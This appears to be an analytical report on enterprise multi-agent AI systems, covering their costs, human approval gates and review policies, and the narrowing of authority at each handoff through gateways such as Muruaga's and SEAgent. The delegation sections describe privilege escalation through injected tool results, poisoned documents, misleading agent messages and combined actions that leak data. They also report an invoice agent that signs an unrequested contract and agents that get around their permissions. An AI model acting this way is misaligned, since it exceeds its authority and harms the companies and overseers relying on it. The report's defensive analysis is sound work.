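The kinds of mistakes the teams made are better evidence that checking helps. Single agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, centralized teams in 8.3%, and independent agents, whose outputs nobody compared, in 24.1%. Central control also reduced contradictions and arithmetic errors. Hybrid teams made more arithmetic errors than single agents, and 12.4% of their cases had coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. An orchestrator that reviews its subagents' work is therefore a sensible default for a company that needs a team, and extra channels between subagents need a specific justification.

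### What the extra agents cost

Model suppliers charge by the token, so more messages cost more. Anthropic reported in 2025 that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Adding agents accounts for only part of that increase, because a single agent working in a loop also uses far more tokens than a chat.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with a single agent is more useful. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only 0.32 times as many successes per token, which implies that they used about 3.1 times as many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that all systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, unless the larger count includes messages and other text outside that budget. The ratio is best taken as a rough guide.

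Each percentage point of improvement from a hybrid team cost about $0.008 per trial with OpenAI's models and about $0.024 with Anthropic's. That is negligible for a bank assessing a loan worth millions, but a retailer handling a million customer queries would pay $8,000 to $24,000 for each point.

Companies sometimes try to save money by mixing strong and weak models. In the study's web-browsing trials, centralized teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Strong subagents helped more than a strong orchestrator, so a company that needs to cut costs should probably downgrade the orchestrator first. These results come from only 13 mixed configurations, all tested on one benchmark.

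DBS instead reduces context by storing memory in the application and sending the model only what is new at each step, Computer Weekly reported. It also limits expensive features to the departments that need them.

### Whether companies see a return

Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, connected an agent to live data from its machines. In an internal benchmark, this cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds, according to Lorica. The gain came from giving one agent good access to data, so it isn't evidence for using several.

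*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan used agents for six months to process invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company reported significant cost savings, but the article gives no figure for them. Salesforce cut back from hundreds of its own agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's internal use of its products, said the company had "chased too much all at once". Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents before deciding that the count wasn't informative.

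In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though more large organizations were now scaling agents. About one in five said operating costs constrained them.

That doesn't show that agents are worthless. The 37% covers every kind of AI, and companies already in that group may be earning more from it than before. Benefits may also arrive late. But saved time becomes profit only if a company uses it to cut costs or sell more. Tan expects DBS's relationship managers to spend the time they save with clients, which could eventually bring in business but wouldn't show in the bank's accounts at first. DBS puts the total value of its data and AI work in 2025 at about S$1 billion, but that figure covers more than 2,000 models in over 430 uses, and the bank doesn't say how much came from the credit-memo agents.

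### Choosing for two business tasks

Suppose the company that sells the folding chair wants to replace the supplier of its faulty hinge. It has to review several hundred possible suppliers, each with its own accounts, safety record and price list, and then reschedule its factory around the new part. The study's results can serve as rough estimates for both tasks, though the company's own results would differ.

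The supplier reviews resemble the financial benchmark, because one agent can study the accounts while another reads the safety record. Suppose a single-agent run costs $0.50 and a centralized team costs 3.1 times as much, or $1.55. For 100 reviews, a single agent would cost $50 and get about 35 right, while a team would cost $155 and get about 63 right. The extra 28 correct reviews would cost $105, or $3.75 each. If an employee needs an hour to redo a failed review, the team is worth it.

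Both options leave many wrong reviews that somebody has to find, so the company should also budget for checking. It should begin by running the best available single agent on about 100 past reviews. If that agent gets 80 right, a team of agents could get at most 20 more right, and the case for building one is much weaker. If it gets 35 right, the company could try one subagent for each type of document, with an orchestrator that compares their claims with the sources.

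Rescheduling the factory is closer to the Minecraft tasks. Each job placed on the schedule uses up parts, machine hours and labor that later jobs need, so an agent can't plan Thursday properly without knowing what Wednesday's jobs will use. At the study's rates, 100 schedules from a single agent would cost $50, and about 57 would be right. A centralized team would cost $155 and get 28 right, so it is the worse choice however valuable a correct schedule is.

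The company should use one agent here and have an ordinary program check each schedule against stock and machine capacity, because the program is cheaper and more reliable than a second agent. If the plan depends on confidential supplier prices, another small program can report to the agent whether an order fits the budget without revealing the prices.

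## How much may agents in production do without a person?

Most production agents that researchers examined in 2025 took at most ten steps before a person intervened. By 2026 some agents ran far longer, but companies still disagreed about whether to let agents change live systems without approval. When an orchestrator starts many subagents, they often produce work faster than one person can check it.

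Companies can control an agent with an approval gate, where the system waits for a person to allow the next action. For example, the enterprise assistant might draft an order for new hinges and wait for the sales manager to approve it. A person can instead review the finished work, but by then the agent may have acted on a mistake.

### What production agents did alone in 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilots.

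In the survey, 68% of these deployed systems ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. Step counts were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams tighten the limits as they approach production. This is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time.

A per-agent step limit restrains a multi-agent system less than it restrains a single agent. Twenty subagents that each stop after ten steps can take 200 steps in total before a person checks their work.

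In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, but it works out how to complete each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updated old code in a sandbox, and automated tests checked its changes.

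People also did much of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agent's output was correct, and 52% used a language model as a judge. Respondents could choose both. The 74% includes checks during development, so it isn't the share of companies that approve each action. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output. Some teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and spot-checked the rest.

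Waiting for a person caused these teams few problems. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interview cases could run in the background. An agent that took five minutes could still be ten times faster than an employee with other work to do.

### Read-only access, sandboxes, wrappers and mirrored permissions

The interviewed teams prioritized output quality over security, and got much of their security by limiting what their agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages and writes a bug report with a proposed plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. Another team put wrapper functions between its agent and the production tools, so the agent can call only those functions and cannot see how the tools work. Another gave its agent the same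 permissions as the person using it.

Each limit leaves some risks in place. Read-only access stops an agent from changing a database, but not from misreporting what it contains, as the data specialist did with the outdated sales table. A read-only agent may also reveal confidential information, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. A wrapper can still allow harm if the functions it offers are unsafe. The team that mirrored users' permissions admitted that its agent could get around those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

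These counts are not reliable estimates of market share. Pan and colleagues began the interviews with their own professional contacts, and recruited survey respondents largely through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and a sample of 31 about 15 points. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work.

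A larger survey from the same period found similar caution. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% of 603 business and technology leaders trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran the survey in July 2025. The sponsors, AWS and the automation company Workato, had little reason to exaggerate their customers' doubts.

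### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Forrester soon described runs that lasted months, which made ten steps look short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The longest one in a thousand of these turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, but the figure then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so long runs were still exceptional.

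By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that, with experience, people stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the data doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments.

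Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified each call without access to the rest of the customer's system, so it may have missed reviews that happened elsewhere.

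A survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions and that only 13% of organizations relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents. The 73% figure counts tool calls and the 69% figure counts decisions, so their closeness is partly luck, but both suggest that human involvement was still normal.

### VentureBeat's reliability survey

VentureBeat's August 2026 survey on reliability had 140 respondents. Plumb reported that among those whose companies deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes to code or systems go into production on automated checks alone, and 24% were building towards this within a year. The combined share of 56% was down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

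The two waves were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August respondents made the final decision on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but that doesn't explain the decline, because Plumb found a fall from 88% to 61% among these decision-makers alone. Other differences between the groups, such as their industries, might still explain it. The rise from 20% to 42% was statistically significant, so random variation is an unlikely explanation, but a significance test can't correct for who chose to answer.

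VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards allowing them. The figure could be from June, or from July and include companies with no autonomous agents, so it doesn't establish a trend. Only one in twenty of those enterprises fully trusted automated evaluation.

They had some reason for doubt. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said that an agent or another language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers at least once in the past year. This figure counts respondents rather than releases, so a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as one with 50.

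Respondents didn't plan to invest more to support the extra approval. In August, 30% said their reliability spending would grow most in human review, compared with 31% in July. If many more companies had really decided to keep their approval gates, one might expect more of them to plan to pay for reviewers.

### How developers check agents' work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They plan the task with the agent, sometimes watch it work, and review the result.

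The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that new instructions didn't correct the agent, so he or she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. Developers understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and even a small change, such as a new font size, could take a long time. Asking the agent for a fix created more review work, because it might also change other parts of the code. A task that needs three attempts may therefore need three full reviews.

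To save time, developers judged the work by the agent's plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. VentureBeat's 61% figure is a reason to be wary of relying on tests, and a gate adds little if the reviewer looks only at the test results. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and took their agreement as a good sign, but two agents that both read the outdated sales table would agree on the wrong totals.

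Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and most of the 17 had generous computing budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. It is reasonable not to watch an agent do a small task, so overseeing long jobs is probably harder than the findings suggest. One developer called checking every step "not scalable if I have to move fast", and switched to writing detailed specifications before the agent began.

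### How much review a reliability target needs

A company could review only the work most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much review this would still require. Their method, from the AI data company Scale AI, finds the cheapest review policy that meets a set reliability target. They tried it with 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. In one kind of case, an agent searches a patient's records to determine whether a kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan, then gives a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

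The company accepts verdicts at or above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the clinicians' success rate on the cases they review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system's reliability had to be above 76% even at the lower end of its confidence range.

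On their own, a system with GPT-5.4 and one with Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts right in the first half of the cases. But to qualify, the GPT-5.4 system needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while the Sonnet 5 system needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 of the 375 test cases, about 84% of them correct, and sent the other 111 to review. With clinicians right 90% of the time, this gives about 321 correct results, or 85.6%.

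That is well above the 76% target, so a review rate below 29.6% could also have worked. The policies included a five-point safety margin above the target, and a system that gives only a few different confidence levels offers few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review in only 10.9% of cases but failed to qualify.

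The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. Suppose a run costs $1 and a clinician's review costs $40. For 1,000 cases, Sonnet 5 would cost $12,840 and GPT-5.4 $16,680, while reviewing every case would cost $41,000.

No clinician reviewed any cases in the experiment, which assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if they were right only 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. Tired or rushed reviewers could fall below these rates, and the policies would then no longer qualify.

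The assumption also explains the study's most discouraging result, that every system needed review in more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. The five-point safety margin raised the effective target to 90%, the same as the clinicians' assumed success rate. The verdicts the policies accepted without review were right less than 90% of the time, so clinicians had to review nearly every case. Better reviewers would make the target easier to reach, but when the agent is less accurate than its reviewers, review cannot make the results more accurate than the reviewers' own.

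These were audits of past care, and the clinician would get involved only after the agent had finished. The experiment didn't test an approval gate in the middle of a job, which changes what the agent does next.

### Twenty subagents and one reviewer

Suppose the company that wants a new hinge supplier has an orchestrator start 20 subagents to investigate one supplier each. Each subagent takes 60 steps, at one step a minute, and must stop for approval after every ten. A person takes two minutes to give each approval.

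Without the gates, the subagents would finish in an hour. With them, there are 120 approvals, which take one person four hours, and the subagents spend most of that time waiting. If w is the time a subagent works between gates and t is the time an approval takes, one reviewer can keep at most

n = 1 + w / t

subagents busy. Here that is 1 + 10 / 2, or six. Six subagents that took the suppliers in turn would finish in about the same four hours as twenty. A single agent with the same gates would need 24 hours, so approval caps the benefit of parallel work at roughly a factor of six but doesn't remove it.

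The company could reduce the load by checking less often or only in certain cases. In the table, reviewing a finished report takes ten minutes.

| What a person checks | Number of checks | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth step | 120 | 4 hours |
| Every finished report | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The 30% of reports with the lowest confidence | 6 | 1 hour |
| Only actions that nobody can undo | About 10 | 20 minutes |

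The last row multiplies 1,200 steps by 0.8%, Anthropic's estimate of the share of tool calls that appear to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls in that sample were for software engineering, so the share could be very different in a purchasing department. A reversible action may also do harm before anyone notices, as the outdated sales forecast would.

Checking each subagent separately also makes inconsistencies between them harder to notice. A person who approves 120 small requests one at a time could easily miss that two subagents have compared prices from different years. Someone who read all 20 reports together would be more likely to notice.

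### Is approval a principle or a bottleneck?

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate design principle even as models improve. Many tasks have no quick automatic check. For example, an insurer may learn that its agent was wrong only when the company loses money or a patient's approval comes late. Experts also know things that are missing from the agent's data. DBS still leaves loan decisions to its credit managers. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 75% of surveyed leaders agreed that people working with agents create more value than agents working alone.

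The opposite view is that requiring a person's approval at every stage removes much of the reason for using agents. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes orchestrators that turn a backlog into continuous work, while people step in only when something fails. He calls this "management by exception". No person reviewed the code for Amazon's emulator, which shows that a large project can proceed with even less human involvement. In the Deloitte survey, 61% of respondents expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight.

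Management by exception depends on noticing the exceptions. Amazon could notice them because it had the real cloud to test against, but the outdated sales table produced no error message for anyone to act on. An agent's own confidence may not help much either. In the medical audits, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 56% and 71% across the 16 systems, compared with 50% for guessing.

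The disagreement is therefore partly about different kinds of work. Requiring approval every few steps is unlikely to last in systems with many subagents, because a company would have to hire reviewers almost as fast as it added agents. Requiring approval for a small number of consequential actions is much easier to justify, especially when an action is hard to undo and no test can tell whether it is right. The hinge order meets both conditions, but the searches that led to it don't need approval.

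### Gartner's forecast that companies will pull agents back

Gartner (2026) likewise advises companies to match their controls to what each agent does. It describes four levels: agents that only read data, agents that advise, agents that act after a person approves every action, and agents that act alone within set limits. It warns that approval at the third level can give a false sense of safety because of time pressure and "approval fatigue". For the fourth level, it recommends continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown, among other controls.

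In the same press release, dated 26 May 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in production. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and it didn't explain in the release how it arrived at the number.

Gartner's forecast looks too high if taken literally. A company can't withdraw an autonomous agent that it never deployed, and only 40% of large-company respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported scaling agents of any kind. Gartner may have expected adoption to grow quickly, counted pilots, or meant 40% of the enterprises that already have autonomous agents. VentureBeat's August results are compatible with a retreat, but they cover what companies allow and plan, and don't link the change to incidents. If making one agent ask for approval again counts as a demotion, 40%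 is much easier to reach, and many of those demotions could be sensible corrections.

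## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

An agent that takes on work from another agent often acts with its own credentials, which may give it far more access than the person who made the request has. The main remedy is to narrow authority at every handoff, so that no subagent can do more than the agent that called it. Software outside the models can do this in under a millisecond. In one set of tests, though, agents in a system built this way failed to complete about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. At most companies, some agents still share credentials, which is a more basic problem.

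### How an agent gets its authority

A database checks a credential, not the agent's prompt, before it answers a query. A company can supply that credential in several ways.

The quickest way to give an agent authority is to lend it a person's login. It can then do everything that person can, and the logs record its actions under the person's name. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as common, with people handing over their passwords and companies running agents on employees' own computers.

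A service account is a login that belongs to a program. Several agents may share a service account or an API key, which is a string of characters that software sends in place of a password. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it. If the enterprise assistant's specialists all use one key, the sales database can't distinguish between them, so it has to give them all the same access. Cancelling the key cuts them all off.

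A token is a credential that can specify a user, a resource, the permitted actions and an expiry time. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program obtain a token without learning the user's password. A company can also give each agent its own identity and link that identity to the user the agent is working for. NIST recommends this because the logs can then record both which user made the request and which agent acted.

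Verifying an agent's identity doesn't establish what it may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that "a runtime credential is not task authority." Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, told VentureBeat that Cisco regularly sees incidents among its customers in which an agent passes every identity check and then reaches data nobody meant it to access.

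### Where the original limits get lost

Suppose the sales manager who asked about folding chairs is allowed to see sales records but not payroll. The company's application can check these permissions because it authenticated the manager. If it sends the orchestrator only the text of the question, the orchestrator doesn't receive them and works under its own service account.

The orchestrator then writes an assignment for the data specialist. It may add "do not use payroll data", but that limit is now a sentence in a prompt, which a model can misread and injected text can override. The specialist queries the database with its own credentials, which cover payroll because it also answers questions from the personnel department. Since the credentials are valid and permit the query, the database will run it even if it includes payroll data. The forty-minute forecasting job may also keep its access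 long after the manager has logged off.

Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, can record the whole chain of delegation inside the token, from manager to orchestrator to specialist, which helps an investigator afterwards. But *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. The standard leaves each company to work out a smaller scope for each handoff, and it doesn't account for what the agents have already done.

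### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app. Between agents, the request is an ordinary message. A contractor with no access to payroll might ask the enterprise assistant for a cost forecast "broken down by employee". If the orchestrator accepts this as a sales question, the data specialist agent will look up the salaries.

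Ji and colleagues define the general problem, privilege escalation, by what a request needs. For a request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions, including messages between agents, that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ ∉ T_q. Even a needless lookup counts, whether or not the user could have done it personally. Nobody has a list of the actions in T_q when the request arrives, so any real defence has to approximate it with rules.

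The paper identifies five routes to escalation. Three also exist with a single agent: a malicious user's prompt, injected text in a tool's results, and poisoned documents in a database the agent searches. Multi-agent systems add two more: misleading messages from other agents and untrustworthy third-party agents.

An agent can escalate its authority without an attacker's involvement. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so the work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

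Permitted actions can also combine to produce a forbidden result. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents by doing both. In a multi-agent system, one agent might read the documents and another send the email, so someone reviewing either agent's permissions alone would find nothing wrong.

### The narrowing rule

The usual answer to the confused deputy is a rule about each handoff:

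Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

Grant(child) is the most the company ever lets that agent do. Scope(parent) is what the delegating agent may do for this particular request, which in turn can't exceed what the user may do. The child gets at most the overlap. For the data specialist working on the manager's question, this gives:

| Action | Orchestrator's scope for this request | Data specialist's grant | Data specialist's scope |
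|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales and returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll | No | Yes | No |
| Draft a purchase order | Yes | No | No |
| Change sales records | No | No | No |

In the payroll row, the specialist can use its payroll access to answer the personnel department's questions but not the manager's, which prevents the confused deputy problem. The sign is ⊆ rather than = because the orchestrator may pass on less than the overlap, such as access to returns for only one product.

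The rule conflicts with another part of the assistant's design. The manager isn't allowed to read the confidential audit that blames the supplier's hinge, so a knowledge specialist working for the manager can't read it either, and the assistant's answer has to leave out the explanation. The company could instead let managers request the cause of a product fault, and have a separate service read the audits and return only the cause. That service would be a deputy by design, with more authority than the people it serves. It would need much tougher testing than the other specialists, because a successful attack on it could still expose the audit.

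### How *Bounded Agents* enforces the rule

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, attaches a signed record of authority to each session. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds the record, narrows it at each handoff and checks every tool call against it. The models can't edit it. A scope has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X): permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and forbidden combinations of actions. At a handoff, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the one set for the child's role:

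S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions shrink to what both scopes contain, while prohibitions accumulate.

The record also carries budgets for the number of handoffs, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains and computing cost. Whatever a parent has already used counts against its child's budgets from the start. Before allowing an action, the gateway also checks that the action fits the task declared at the start and, if it is high-impact, has a single-use approval. If the gateway can't reach the audit log, it refuses the action.

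Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. One, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that the resources within an agent's reach are always a subset of those within its parent's reach. A resource is within reach if it is in scope and its risk score fits the remaining budget. Suppose a company scores its sales database at 0.2 and its ordering system at 0.5, and sets a risk budget of 0.6. Once the orchestrator has used the database, 0.4 remains, so neither it nor any agent below it can place an order. The proof requires that scopes narrow at each handoff, that risk already used by a parent counts against its children's budgets, and that every agent uses the same risk scores.

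The theorem compares each agent with the one above it, so it doesn't cap the combined effect of twenty subagents working side by side. The gateway would have to count them all against one budget to do that. The theorem also covers only what an agent can reach directly, so it wouldn't have stopped the data specialist's stale totals from spoiling the regional forecasts.

Under the other theorem, Composition Soundness, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires both action types in at least one pair the company has listed. The gateway refuses whichever action of a listed pair comes second, because it has already recorded the first. It must check actions one at a time, because otherwise two subagents could each get permission before it had recorded the other's action. The list must also stay fixed during the session.

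The list of forbidden pairs must above all be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data-stealing attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. Forbidding pairs doesn't block some longer routes, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and sending the file to a colleague, so the system can also forbid ordered sequences. But it keeps no history between sessions, so an agent could still read a document in one session and send it in the next.

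### What the protection costs

Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results didn't depend on the model's judgement. The test covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack, across the four simulated workplaces in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the workplace and the kind of attack, and never succeeded with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

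Attacks that need only one permitted action are much harder to stop. In InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded. A gateway that checks only the type of action can't tell a payment to the right supplier from a payment to the wrong one.

Muruaga also measured how often agents finished the user's task, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 949 pairings of tasks and attacks. In the "interactive" setting, the experiment simulated a person approving any action that lacked only approval. In the "strict" setting, the gateway refused those actions.

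| Simulated workplace | No gateway | Interactive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack messaging | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| Overall change, in percentage points | | −8.6 | −13.9 |

The success rate without the gateway, weighted by the number of pairings, was about 84%. The interactive setting therefore lost about one in ten of the tasks that would have succeeded, and the strict setting lost about one in six. A company's first attempt could well lose more, because Muruaga wrote separate rules for each workplace and corrected unworkable policies before the final runs, and the simulated reviewer approved every request.

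Speed is a much smaller concern. The gateway's decision took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of calls on an idle machine with a laptop-class processor. This figure excludes network delays and the time to write to the log, but a single model call usually takes seconds.

The evidence on delegation itself is thinner. It consists of 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and all 99 matched the model's predictions. Muruaga has no data from production, and nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine.

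### Mandatory access control

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, instead uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor programs can relax. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and document database, tracks how information moves among them, and applies its rules to the paths the information takes. Depending on the rule, it allows an action, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. In the enterprise assistant, a rule might block payroll data from reaching any user outside the personnel department, however many agents it passes through.

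SEAgent blocked every attack in its tests, including confused-deputy attacks, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. In a multi-agent benchmark, it raised goal success by up to 10.7% and cut token use by more than 38%. The gain probably comes from the part of SEAgent that selects which earlier context an agent reads, since security checks rarely improve results.

Muruaga compared the two approaches using a simplified simulation of SEAgent. In the InjecAgent benchmark, 1.7% of data-stealing attacks succeeded against the simulation and none against Muruaga's system. For disruptive attacks in another benchmark, the rates were 60% and 0%. But 59.2% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks succeeded against the simulation, whereas Ji and colleagues reported that no attacks succeeded against the real system across their benchmarks. Either the simulation is a poor substitute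 for SEAgent or the tests differed in important ways, so the comparison doesn't show which system is safer.

The designs suit different risks. SEAgent tracks data, so it suits keeping payroll or the audit confidential. Muruaga's system limits what each agent in a chain may do and spend, which matters more for placing orders. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so their tests provide little evidence about cases like the invoice agent's.

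### What companies actually do

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 companies with more than 100 employees. At 74 of them (69%), at least some agents shared credentials. About 32% said every agent had its own limited identity, but respondents could choose several answers, and some of this group apparently reported shared credentials too. VentureBeat counts only 22 companies (21%) as giving every agent its own identity, which is probably the better estimate.

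Among the companies with shared credentials, 63.5% had had a security incident or near-miss, compared with 40.9% of those 22. VentureBeat considers the gap suggestive. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Companies that share credentials may also differ in other ways.

A company can limit its agents' permissions and still let them share credentials. In VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, which appears to cover a later wave, about two-thirds of companies enforced limited permissions while agents ran, and nearly two-thirds had agents that shared credentials. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least about three in ten companies did both. Their controls may still work at a gateway that can tell the agents apart, but an agent that uses the shared key to reach a database by another route has all the access the key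 allows.

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates and the security company Cequence surveyed 202 IT and security leaders. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reported that 34.2% checked an agent's authorization when it tried to act. The others relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set once and left in place.

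In the same survey, only 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials, far below VentureBeat's 69%. Much of the difference is probably due to how the questions were worded. Another 54.5% said they enforced unique identities, and 32.2% said they required them without enforcing them consistently. Respondents therefore seem to have described their general policy, whereas VentureBeat counted any sharing. A company with a sound policy and a few old shared keys could truthfully report unique identities in this survey and shared credentials in VentureBeat's.

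Permissions can outlast the work they were granted for if nobody reviews them. Companies in the Cequence survey had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those pilots had received production credentials that nobody fully cleaned up, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Cequence sells security products and benefits from such findings, but any working credentials left over from an abandoned pilot are still a security risk.

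### Can permissions keep up with the tasks?

One objection is that companies can't issue new permissions for every task. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organizations said authentication and credential handling for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering. If each of the twenty subagents investigating hinge suppliers needed even one day, the company would need twenty days of engineering to prepare for a one-hour job. An orchestrator may also create subagents for tasks that nobody foresaw.

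That is a strong argument against setting permissions by hand for each task, but software can derive them while the agents run. OpenAI describes a design in which each request creates a task token. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one action. Engineers set up each kind of agent once. Muruaga needed only three to nine forbidden pairs and at most eight longer sequences for any one workplace or benchmark, and narrowing the record at a handoff typically took about 0.015 milliseconds. NIST says standards already exist for short-lived, tightly limited tokens, but standards for passing narrowed authority along a chain of people and agents are still in development.

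If the orchestrator's model decides how much authority a new task needs, it may choose badly, but the narrowing rule limits the damage because a subagent can never receive more authority than the orchestrator has. The more common problem is too little authority, which causes the subagent to fail or ask a person for more. These requests can contribute to approval fatigue, a concern NIST shares with Gartner.

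The objection is hardest to answer where agents can bypass the gateway. A coding agent running on an employee's computer under the employee's login can reach anything the employee can. NIST expects companies to keep using agents this way and suggests confining them to a hardened harness or a sandbox.

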